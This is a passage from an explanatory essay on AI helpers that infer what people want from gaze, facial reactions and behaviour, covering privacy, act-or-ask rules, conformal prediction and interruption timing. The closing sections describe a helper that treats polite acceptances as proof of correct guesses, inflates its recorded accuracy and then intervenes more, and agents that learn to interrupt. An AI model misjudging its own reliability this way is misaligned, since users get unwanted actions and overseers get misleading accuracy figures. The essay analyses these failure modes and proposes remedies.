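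Twenty-two people each spent one week with the assistant, one with a simple reminder of their stated intention, and one with a program that only recorded their activity. By the model's estimate, they were off task 10.4 per cent of the time with the assistant and 16.6 per cent with the simple reminder, a difference of just under three minutes in an average session of about 46 minutes. The same kind of model sent the reminders and measured the distraction, so people may partly have learned to avoid whatever it flagged. But they also rated themselves slightly higher on keeping to their intentions with the assistant, at 4.44 out of 5 compared with 4.23.

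Stating an intention seems to help even without much AI. People reported more focus with the simple reminder than with the program that only recorded them, and many said typing the intention made them use the computer more deliberately.

The assistant's drawbacks were interruptions and extra work. People found it more disruptive than either alternative. They gave feedback on 161 of its judgements and marked 50 as wrong. One person was frustrated at having to answer its questions at the start of every session.

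This study did not compare typed intentions with gaze, but a helper could use both. If a cook says "I need something to use instead of paprika", a later look at the empty jar is unlikely to be a request for more paprika. A look at the cumin is then useful evidence, because the helper already knows that the cook wants a substitute.

### Which devices measure gaze

The Apple Vision Pro shines invisible infrared light on each eye and records it with cameras inside the headset. It uses gaze mainly to let the wearer select things. Apple says it neither receives eye input nor shares it with apps or websites. The measurements taken during eye setup also stay on the device.

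The Samsung Galaxy XR, which Collins and colleagues used in their experiment, also has built-in eye tracking, as does the older Meta Quest Pro. *Investigating the Effect of Encumbrance on Gaze- and Touch-based Target Acquisition* (2025) notes that recent iPhones also offer gaze control with a dwell time as an option.

Ordinary smart glasses that rely on a camera and audio mainly provide help that the wearer asks for, according to *From Seeing to Acting* (2026). Their cameras face outwards, so software can only estimate from the video where the wearer is looking.

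Glasses with a camera or an AI agent don't necessarily have an eye tracker, though new products can make this easy to overlook. *Meta's Muse AI agent is coming to its AI glasses* (Shanklin, 2026) describes a wearer having the agent book a flight while out jogging. *The first batch of Android XR smartglasses made me rethink my stance* (Rutherford, 2026) covers Google's first such glasses, which have no display. A wearer who looks at a departures board and says "book that one" may reasonably expect the glasses to detect which flight they were looking at, but without an eye tracker the glasses have only a wide view of the board.

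After Apple presented the Vision Pro, Tech Policy Press' *where you look is personal* reported that Apple's policy of withholding gaze data from both itself and outside developers was not the industry standard. It added that companies were interested in using eye tracking to monitor attention, analyse behaviour and sell advertising.

### Consent to being read

People can usually keep a wish private by staying silent and keeping their hands still, but they can't keep their eyes still without losing sight of what they are doing. *Gazeify Then Voiceify* (2026) points out that systems can use unintentional gaze to infer attention or intent without the user's full awareness. In Aronson and Admoni's robot experiment, most participants did not notice that any version of the robot was responding to their eyes, although they knew they were in a study.

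Agreeing to eye tracking once, during setup, is weak consent to everything a system might later infer. A person may be happy for a headset to detect which button they are looking at, but not to infer that they read slowly or are attracted to a colleague. These uses need separate permission, even if they rely on the same sensor.

Gaze can reveal interests that a person never acts on. iDrop News' *Here's How the Vision Pro Keeps Your Private Stuff Private* quotes Apple's examples, which include "links you almost clicked". Suppose someone browsing recipes in a headset looks for a long time at a page for people with diabetes, then chooses lasagne. An app that received the gaze data, and not just the choice, might guess that the person has diabetes. That could be wrong, since the person may have been thinking of a guest.

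The evidence on health is more mixed. In a 2022 survey summarised in *Gaze-Based HCI and Usability Research*, Plopski and colleagues warn that continuous gaze data contains information about health, identity and mental state. Some conditions, such as nystagmus, affect the eyes directly. Autism is much harder to infer from gaze, so a guess about one person would often be wrong, but an insurer or employer could still act on it. Gaze can also help to identify people, even when their names are removed from the recordings. In the sitcom experiment by Keles and colleagues, a program matched many viewers across two episodes from their gaze alone.

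### The case for processing gaze on the device

Most apps need only the user's selection, not a record of everything they looked at first. AppleInsider quotes Apple as saying that what people look at, and for how long, "may reveal our thought process". Apple's operating system therefore processes eye movements itself and sends apps only the wearer's selections, so developers have no other gaze data to sell or leak. This is a good argument for keeping gaze data on the device whenever gaze is used to control something.

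An assistant that interprets gaze is harder to design this way. Danry and colleagues calculated the direction of gaze locally, but their system then sent the marked images to GPT-4.1 through an online service. At two pairs of images a second, it would send 7,200 pairs in an hour, each showing what was in front of the wearer and which part they were looking at. The study had ethical approval and informed consent, but a product worn all day would collect far more data.

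One compromise would be to run a smaller model on the glasses and send out only its conclusion, such as "the reader may be stuck on the word 'asthenosphere'". This would reveal much less than sending the images. But the smaller model might make more mistakes, and some conclusions are more sensitive than the raw data. For example, a file of gaze coordinates means little to most people, but a note saying that an employee struggles to read contracts is easy to understand and misuse.

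In the laptop study, Choi and colleagues masked sensitive details before storing screenshots, but about half of the users still raised privacy concerns, and one turned the assistant off when handling payments. The researchers suggest that people might feel more at ease if the model ran entirely on their own computer.

Local processing also doesn't prevent the device from acting on a wrong inference. Danry and colleagues recommend telling users what a system senses and infers, keeping as little raw data as possible and letting people control when sensing is active. An off switch gives the wearer a real choice if the device remains useful without gaze, but it doesn't protect a housemate who walks into view of the camera while sensing is on.

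## Experiments on checking a guess about what someone wants

A helper that has guessed what someone wants can check the guess before doing anything with serious consequences. It can ask, or start acting on the guess and watch how the person reacts. Researchers have tested both methods and found them less reliable than they sound.

### Acting, asking and doing nothing

Suppose the cook looks at the empty paprika jar, and a helper thinks with probability p that the cook wants to reorder it. Ordering the paprika brings a benefit b if the guess is right and does harm h if it is wrong. Asking costs c in time and interruption, but the helper then learns what the cook wants and can do that instead. On average, the three options are worth:

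Acting: p × b − (1 − p) × h

Asking: b − c

Doing nothing: 0

Acting therefore beats asking only when:

(1 − p)(b + h) < c

The left-hand side is the average loss from not asking, since a wrong guess loses the benefit and causes the harm. If b is 10, h is 20 and c is 2, the helper should act without asking only when p is above about 93 per cent. If it couldn't ask, acting would be better than doing nothing once p passed two-thirds, so being able to ask raises how likely a guess must be to be right before the helper acts on it.

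This version assumes that the cook wants something. If the probability that they do is only q, asking is worth q × b − c, and with these numbers it beats doing nothing only when q is above 20 per cent. In the invented kitchen where 8 of 26 looks at the jar meant a reorder, asking is worth about 1.1 on average, slightly better than doing nothing, while ordering loses about 10.8. If the cook is draining pasta and an interruption raises c to 4, the helper should keep quiet.

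An inflated p can make the system order when it should ask. The system that counted two looks as ten fixations was 98 per cent sure when it should have been 69 per cent sure. At 98 per cent, ordering appears to be worth 9.4 and asking 8, so the system orders. At 69 per cent, ordering is worth only 0.7, far less than asking. The rule is sound and the system follows it correctly, but with the wrong p it orders paprika that the cook often won't want.

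*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing if the probability was below one threshold, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if it was above a higher one, and asked the user if it was in between. Users could set both thresholds.

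Horvitz points out that the thresholds should depend on the situation. An unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, so the system should need more confidence before it acts. It should need less when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help is then worse. LookOut could also do less when its confidence was lower. If it could not work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week and let the user choose.

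The program learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. If far fewer than half of a user's own messages concerned meetings, its first estimates may well have been too high, although it kept learning from that user's actions. Every later system of this kind depends on p in the same way.

### A robot that doubts its own list of goals

A system can't estimate p properly if the true goal is missing from its list. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, gave a robot a way to notice this. Their method uses β, the number that sets how consistently people act on their goals in the noisily rational model. Most systems fix β in advance. This one estimates it along with the goal:

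P(goal, β | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal, β) × P(goal, β)

If one of the listed goals explains the behaviour well, a high β fits best. If none does, the best fit for every goal is a β close to zero. The robot then treats the behaviour as random rather than as evidence for any goal, so its beliefs barely change.

An invented example shows the difference. A robot knows that a cook may want paprika from the shelf or milk from the fridge. Going to the right place takes no extra effort, and going to the other takes 4 extra units. The cook goes to the sink, which takes 3 extra units for someone who wants paprika and 4 for someone who wants milk. With β fixed at 2, the robot becomes 88 per cent sure that the cook wants paprika, only because the sink is slightly less wasteful for that goal. If the robot instead starts by treating 0 and 2 as equally likely values of β, it ends up more than 99 per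 cent sure that β is 0, and its belief in paprika stays at about 50 per cent.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could at that point stop and ask, which suits a shared task, or ignore the input and carry on with its original plan.

In a test of the method, 12 people guided a robot arm by hand as it moved a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's list of things a person might care about contained efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. When people steered the cup away from the laptop, the robot had high confidence in the right explanation for 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they steered it away from their own bodies, which was not on the list, the robot had low confidence in every explanation.

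Then the researchers changed the starting position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body now happened to avoid the laptop too, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop. The method can't detect this error because one of the listed goals did explain the movement. Other demonstrations from the same position did not fit the laptop explanation, so pooling all 12 lowered the robot's confidence, but a single glance at a jar provides no other examples to pool.

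The method also assigned low confidence to some competent people's movements. By the robot's measure, the best way to keep a cup close to the table was to push it down at once and slide it along. Most people lowered it gradually, so the method treated their natural movement as noise. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish whether low confidence comes from a missing goal or a poor model of how people move.

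A second version of the method worked while the robot was moving. When a person pushed the arm, the robot compared the push with the gentlest one that would have produced the same change in the things it knew about. If the person pushed mostly sideways when a gentler push straight down would have brought a cup just as near the table, they probably wanted something else, and the robot learned less from the push.

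Twelve other people tried both this robot and one that learned fully from every push. When they corrected something on the robot's list, the two did about equally well. When they tried to straighten a tilted cup, which wasn't on the list, the first robot ended up closer to the behaviour they wanted, and they reported having to undo fewer wrong lessons. It still didn't learn to hold the cup upright, and people did not rate it as significantly better at completing the task.

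These experiments used simple movements with a handful of possible motives. A longer list of goals makes it more likely that a wrong one will fit a given behaviour, so the warning should become less sensitive as helpers become more flexible and consider more goals. There is no guarantee of how often the method will catch a mistake.

### Asking when more than one option survives

KnowNo comes with a guarantee. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for robots that take instructions in words, such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal.

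A language model first writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. These probabilities may be badly calibrated, so the system doesn't take them at face value. It uses a method called conformal prediction, which works from past cases where the right answer is known:

1. Collect a few hundred cases of the kind the robot will meet, and have a person mark the right option in each.
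2. For each case, compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Choose an acceptable failure rate, ε, and find the score that a share of about 1 − ε of the cases do not exceed. Call it q.
4. In a new case, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
5. If exactly one option survives, carry it out. Otherwise, ask.

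With 400 cases and an ε of 15 per cent, q is the 341st lowest score. If q is 0.8, the method keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. Suppose the model gives 0.6 to reordering the paprika, 0.25 to finding a substitute and less than 0.2 to every other option. The first two options remain, so the system would have to ask the cook which one they want.

The set of surviving options then contains the right one in at least 85 per cent of new cases, averaged over possible collections of past cases. Ren and colleagues also make q slightly stricter, so that the guarantee has a 99 per cent chance of holding for the particular collection they used. The guarantee does not require the model's probabilities to be accurate. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the system still reached its target, but it asked for help in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent for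 a better model.

In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which the robot knew. The target was 75 per cent.

| Method | Correct plans | Steps on which it asked |
|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 76% | 58% |
| Adding up the model's own probabilities | 76% | 72% |
| Never asking | 41% | 0% |

Calibration reduced the number of questions somewhat, and asking made a very large difference. But the robot still asked at least once in 92 per cent of trials. A person might put up with that from a robot sorting food, but probably not from glasses worn all day.

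The guarantee depends on conditions that would be hard to meet with a helper that reads gaze. New cases must resemble the ones used for calibration, so the guarantee would no longer hold if a cook started staring at jars to request them. The person must also answer faithfully. Finally, the text given to the model must describe the scene correctly, which it would not do if an eye tracker recorded the cook as looking at the wrong jar.

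Even when all this holds, the guarantee applies only to the average success rate. If one case in ten is unusual, a robot that succeeds in 90 per cent of ordinary cases and 40 per cent of unusual ones still meets an 85 per cent target. People with unusual habits could therefore get poor results indefinitely.

The guarantee also covers the cases in which the robot asked for help. In a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo asked in 67 per cent of cases and had the right plan in 87 per cent. If all the failures came from cases in which it did not ask, it would have been wrong in 39 per cent of those. The true figure may be much lower, but the guarantee does not rule out one this high. People are most exposed to a confident misreading in these cases, because the robot acts without asking.

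The test also doesn't account for the stakes. If only one option survives, the system acts, whether that means moving a block or turning on a hob. A designer could set a lower ε for dangerous actions, but would then have to reintroduce the costs used in the act-or-ask rule.

### When to interrupt

KnowNo's robots already had an instruction, so their users expected to deal with them, but a proactive agent has to decide whether to speak at all. *ProAgentBench* (2026) therefore scores when an agent decides to help separately from the help itself. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that timing matters as much as content.

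Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, turned the decision into a formula with two probabilities, one that the user needs help and one that they would accept it. Their agent speaks only when:

P(accept) ≥ F ÷ (F + P(need) × M)

F is the penalty for a false alarm and M is the penalty for missing a chance to help. If the two penalties are equal and the user certainly needs help, the agent speaks when the user is at least 50 per cent likely to accept. If there is only a one in four chance that the user needs help, the user has to be at least 80 per cent likely to accept. When the estimate is close to the threshold, the agent reasons for longer before deciding.

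*PRISM* tested when AI agents offer help, using 233 recorded sequences of people coding, writing and going about daily life. Older general models rarely missed a chance to help but offered it far too often. About half of GPT-4o's offers were unwanted, compared with 23 per cent for the *PRISM* agent. The labels for whether help was wanted came mainly from a vote among three AI models, which agreed with human volunteers on 89 per cent of a sample. Human experts who judged the *PRISM* agent's offers put the unwanted share slightly higher, at 26 per cent.

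The formula helped only once the model's probabilities were reliable. With the untrained model, the formula's threshold produced more false alarms than a fixed cut-off of 50 per cent (32 per cent of offers compared with 28) and missed more chances to help.

Fu and colleagues also tested offering help based only on the chance that the person would accept it, ignoring whether they needed it. More than half of the agent's offers were then false alarms (they report 62.5 per cent, though the precision in the same table implies about 54). They attribute this to people often accepting help that is useful but badly timed. An agent that learned only from acceptances would therefore learn to interrupt people.

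Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, had 89 people hold 35 typed group chats about research or travel plans. Afterwards the participants themselves wrote 384 messages that an AI could usefully have contributed, and marked the best moment to send each one and the period in which it would have been acceptable. The researchers then had 15 models choose when to send the same messages.

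| Who chose the moment | Matched someone's ideal moment | Too early for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Models that saw the whole chat | 57.8% | not comparable |
| Models deciding live | 19.0% | 46.4% |
| People outside the group, deciding live | 23.7% | 39.7% |

Random choice would have matched the ideal moment 3.7 per cent of the time. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, reached 32.8 per cent live, better than the outsiders. Even a member of the group matched the others' ideal moment only about 41 per cent of the time, so the task is hard for anyone.

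The models gave relevance as their only reason for speaking 93 per cent of the time and almost never considered waiting. The live task may also have contributed to the problem, because a model could speak at every turn and could not take a message back. With a 2 per cent chance of speaking wrongly at each turn, it would have spoken too soon in about 40 per cent of cases where the right moment was 25 turns away. A helper that monitors someone's eyes all day has many more chances to speak too soon.

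These chats were typed, so people couldn't show with a glance that they were busy. *ProAgent* (2025) studied a setting closer to the kitchen example. Twenty people tried an assistant that used sensors to decide when to help in daily life. Several liked that it left them alone while they browsed in shops and offered help when they showed interest in a product. The researchers concluded that the presence of a relevant object is not enough to justify an offer, and that an assistant should look for cues of intent. In the kitchen, an empty jar may sit on the shelf all week, so its presence alone doesn't show that someone wants help with it now.

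### Reactions as feedback

A helper that has already started to act can check its guess against the person's facial reactions. This takes no effort from the person and could reveal errors that the helper would never find by itself. For example, if the person's true goal isn't on a robot's list of possible goals, the robot may not detect a problem with its plan, but the person watching will notice one.

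In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recorded people's faces as they watched a program do a task imperfectly. They trained a neural network to connect the facial reactions with how well the program was doing. From new recordings, the network could rank events in the task from better to worse. Live reactions then improved the program's behaviour, and the same network could also evaluate a robot arm's movements in a different task. This suggests that some reactions to a machine's mistakes are not specific to one task.

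The people in this experiment had little to do but watch. Expressions can be harder to interpret when someone is busy with a task. For example, a cook who frowns while a robot reaches for the cumin may be reacting to the robot or to the onions.

Candon and colleagues (2023), in *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences for Their Behavior*, recorded people while they were busy playing an online game with a computer-controlled partner that could help in different ways. They tested whether the players' nonverbal behaviour helped to predict which kind of help they preferred, and found that it did, alongside information about the game. Using the face as evidence alongside other information is more modest than judging preferences from the face alone, and probably more realistic.

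People vary a great deal in how visibly they react. Hayes, Moosaei and Riek (2016), in *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes*, had 11 people teach a small humanoid robot the Hokey Pokey. The robot made a planned mistake, either adding movements or cutting a sequence short. Two coders counted the smiles, frowns, head tilts and other reactions that participants showed while the robot danced. The participants thought the study was about how well they could teach.

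People showed about 32 reactions each on average. Three people showed no more than a dozen each and mostly stood still, even when they had spotted a mistake. The researchers found it very difficult to predict what these three would tell the robot. One person showed more than 77 reactions and was easy to predict. Some people reacted late, and others let a mistake pass, perhaps to get on with the session. A robot that treated a calm face as approval would have kept dancing incorrectly when taught by the three people who rarely reacted.

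A calm face is only weak evidence that a robot has done what someone wanted. In an invented example, a robot gets one action in ten wrong, and a person frowns after 40 per cent of the wrong actions and 10 per cent of the right ones. A frown raises the chance of a mistake from 10 to 31 per cent, which is a good reason to pause and ask. The absence of a frown lowers it only to 7 per cent, so watching for frowns can't replace asking.

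### How much a face reveals

These systems may not be detecting annoyance or satisfaction. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence for inferring emotions from facial expressions and found it weak. People scowl around 30 per cent of the time when they are angry, which is more often than chance would predict, but they also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. The links vary with culture and situation, so the review concludes that software can detect a scowl but can't confidently infer anger from it.

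Cowen, Sauter and colleagues replied in the same journal, in *Mapping the Passions* (2019), that the dispute has focused too much on six basic emotions and six stereotyped faces. In their view, people distinguish dozens of emotions and express them through the face, voice and body together. Cowen and other colleagues later used a neural network to classify expressions in millions of online videos. They reported in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021) that certain expressions tended to occur in similar situations around the world, such as weddings or fireworks.

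This is good evidence that expressions aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence about what any one person feels, because the network learned its categories from human raters and nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt. The two sides are also partly answering different questions, since an average link across millions of videos can be real and still predict poorly what one person feels at a given moment.

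A helper may not need to settle the argument. In *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI*, a review of research on human-robot interaction, Bremers, Pabst and colleagues (2023) advise treating a social cue as something that may correlate with a failure, without giving it an intrinsic meaning. The EMPATHIC network does roughly this by connecting faces directly with how well the task is going. Barrett's criticism applies less to such a system, because it doesn't try to identify anger, but it still applies in part. If people frown the same way when they chop onions as when they dislike the robot, the frown will correlate only weakly with failure.

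Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover a private kitchen. Outside those settings, the act permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk and requires whoever deploys a system to inform the people exposed to it.

The act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include data about behaviour. Detecting an obvious smile or hand movement doesn't count unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A home assistant that infers intentions from eye movements may therefore fall under the definition even if it doesn't infer how its user feels. A robot in a restaurant kitchen that infers a chef's irritation from a frown would probably be illegal. There is a better argument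 for allowing one that only links frowns with dropped plates, but it is hard to predict how regulators would treat that argument.

### When help changes the choice

The most obvious way to check a guess is to see whether the person accepts the help. Acceptance suggests that the guess was right but doesn't prove it. If a robot picks up a mango for a customer, the customer may take it just because the robot is already holding it.

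Newman, Biswas and colleagues tested this in *Examining the Effects of Anticipatory Robot Assistance on Human Decision Making* (2020). Ninety-nine people each chose objects for a robot arm to fetch. The robot predicted each choice from the person's gaze. Before the person announced the choice, the arm moved towards the predicted object, moved away from it or stayed still. Asking people what they want may affect what they choose, so the experiment used gaze to measure their intentions without asking.

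Trends in the results and comments from participants suggested that the robot's movement changed people's decisions, and that the direction of the movement mattered. These trends are not firm results, and the effect may be small. Such an effect would be consistent with the small average effect of gaze on choice, and with the participants in Aronson and Admoni's experiment who gave up and changed their goal to suit the robot. People have good reasons to go along with a machine that is nearly right, such as saving time or not wanting to start again.

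A small effect can still distort a robot's record of its own accuracy. Suppose the robot guesses right 60 per cent of the time. People accept its help in 95 per cent of those cases, and in half of the cases where the guess is wrong, because the help is close enough. Acceptance then raises the probability that the guess was right from 60 to 74 per cent. But if the robot counts every acceptance as a correct guess, it will record an accuracy of 77 per cent instead of 60.

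Recalibrating on those records would make matters worse. The helper would learn to report 77 per cent where it should report 60, which is above the two-thirds mark at which acting beats doing nothing in the earlier example. It would then help more often and collect more polite acceptances, which would seem to confirm its confidence. KnowNo's guarantee would not prevent this if the answers labelled correct in its calibration cases were really acceptances, because it would then cover what people put up with rather than what they want.

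To keep the robot's guess from influencing the choice used to check it, a designer can have the robot withhold its guess on a random selection of occasions, perhaps one in twenty. The designer can then compare the guess with what the person chooses unprompted. Asking an open question before revealing the guess would serve much the same purpose. "What do you need?" takes longer to answer than "More paprika?", but a tired, half-persuaded cook is less likely to answer it with the robot's idea.
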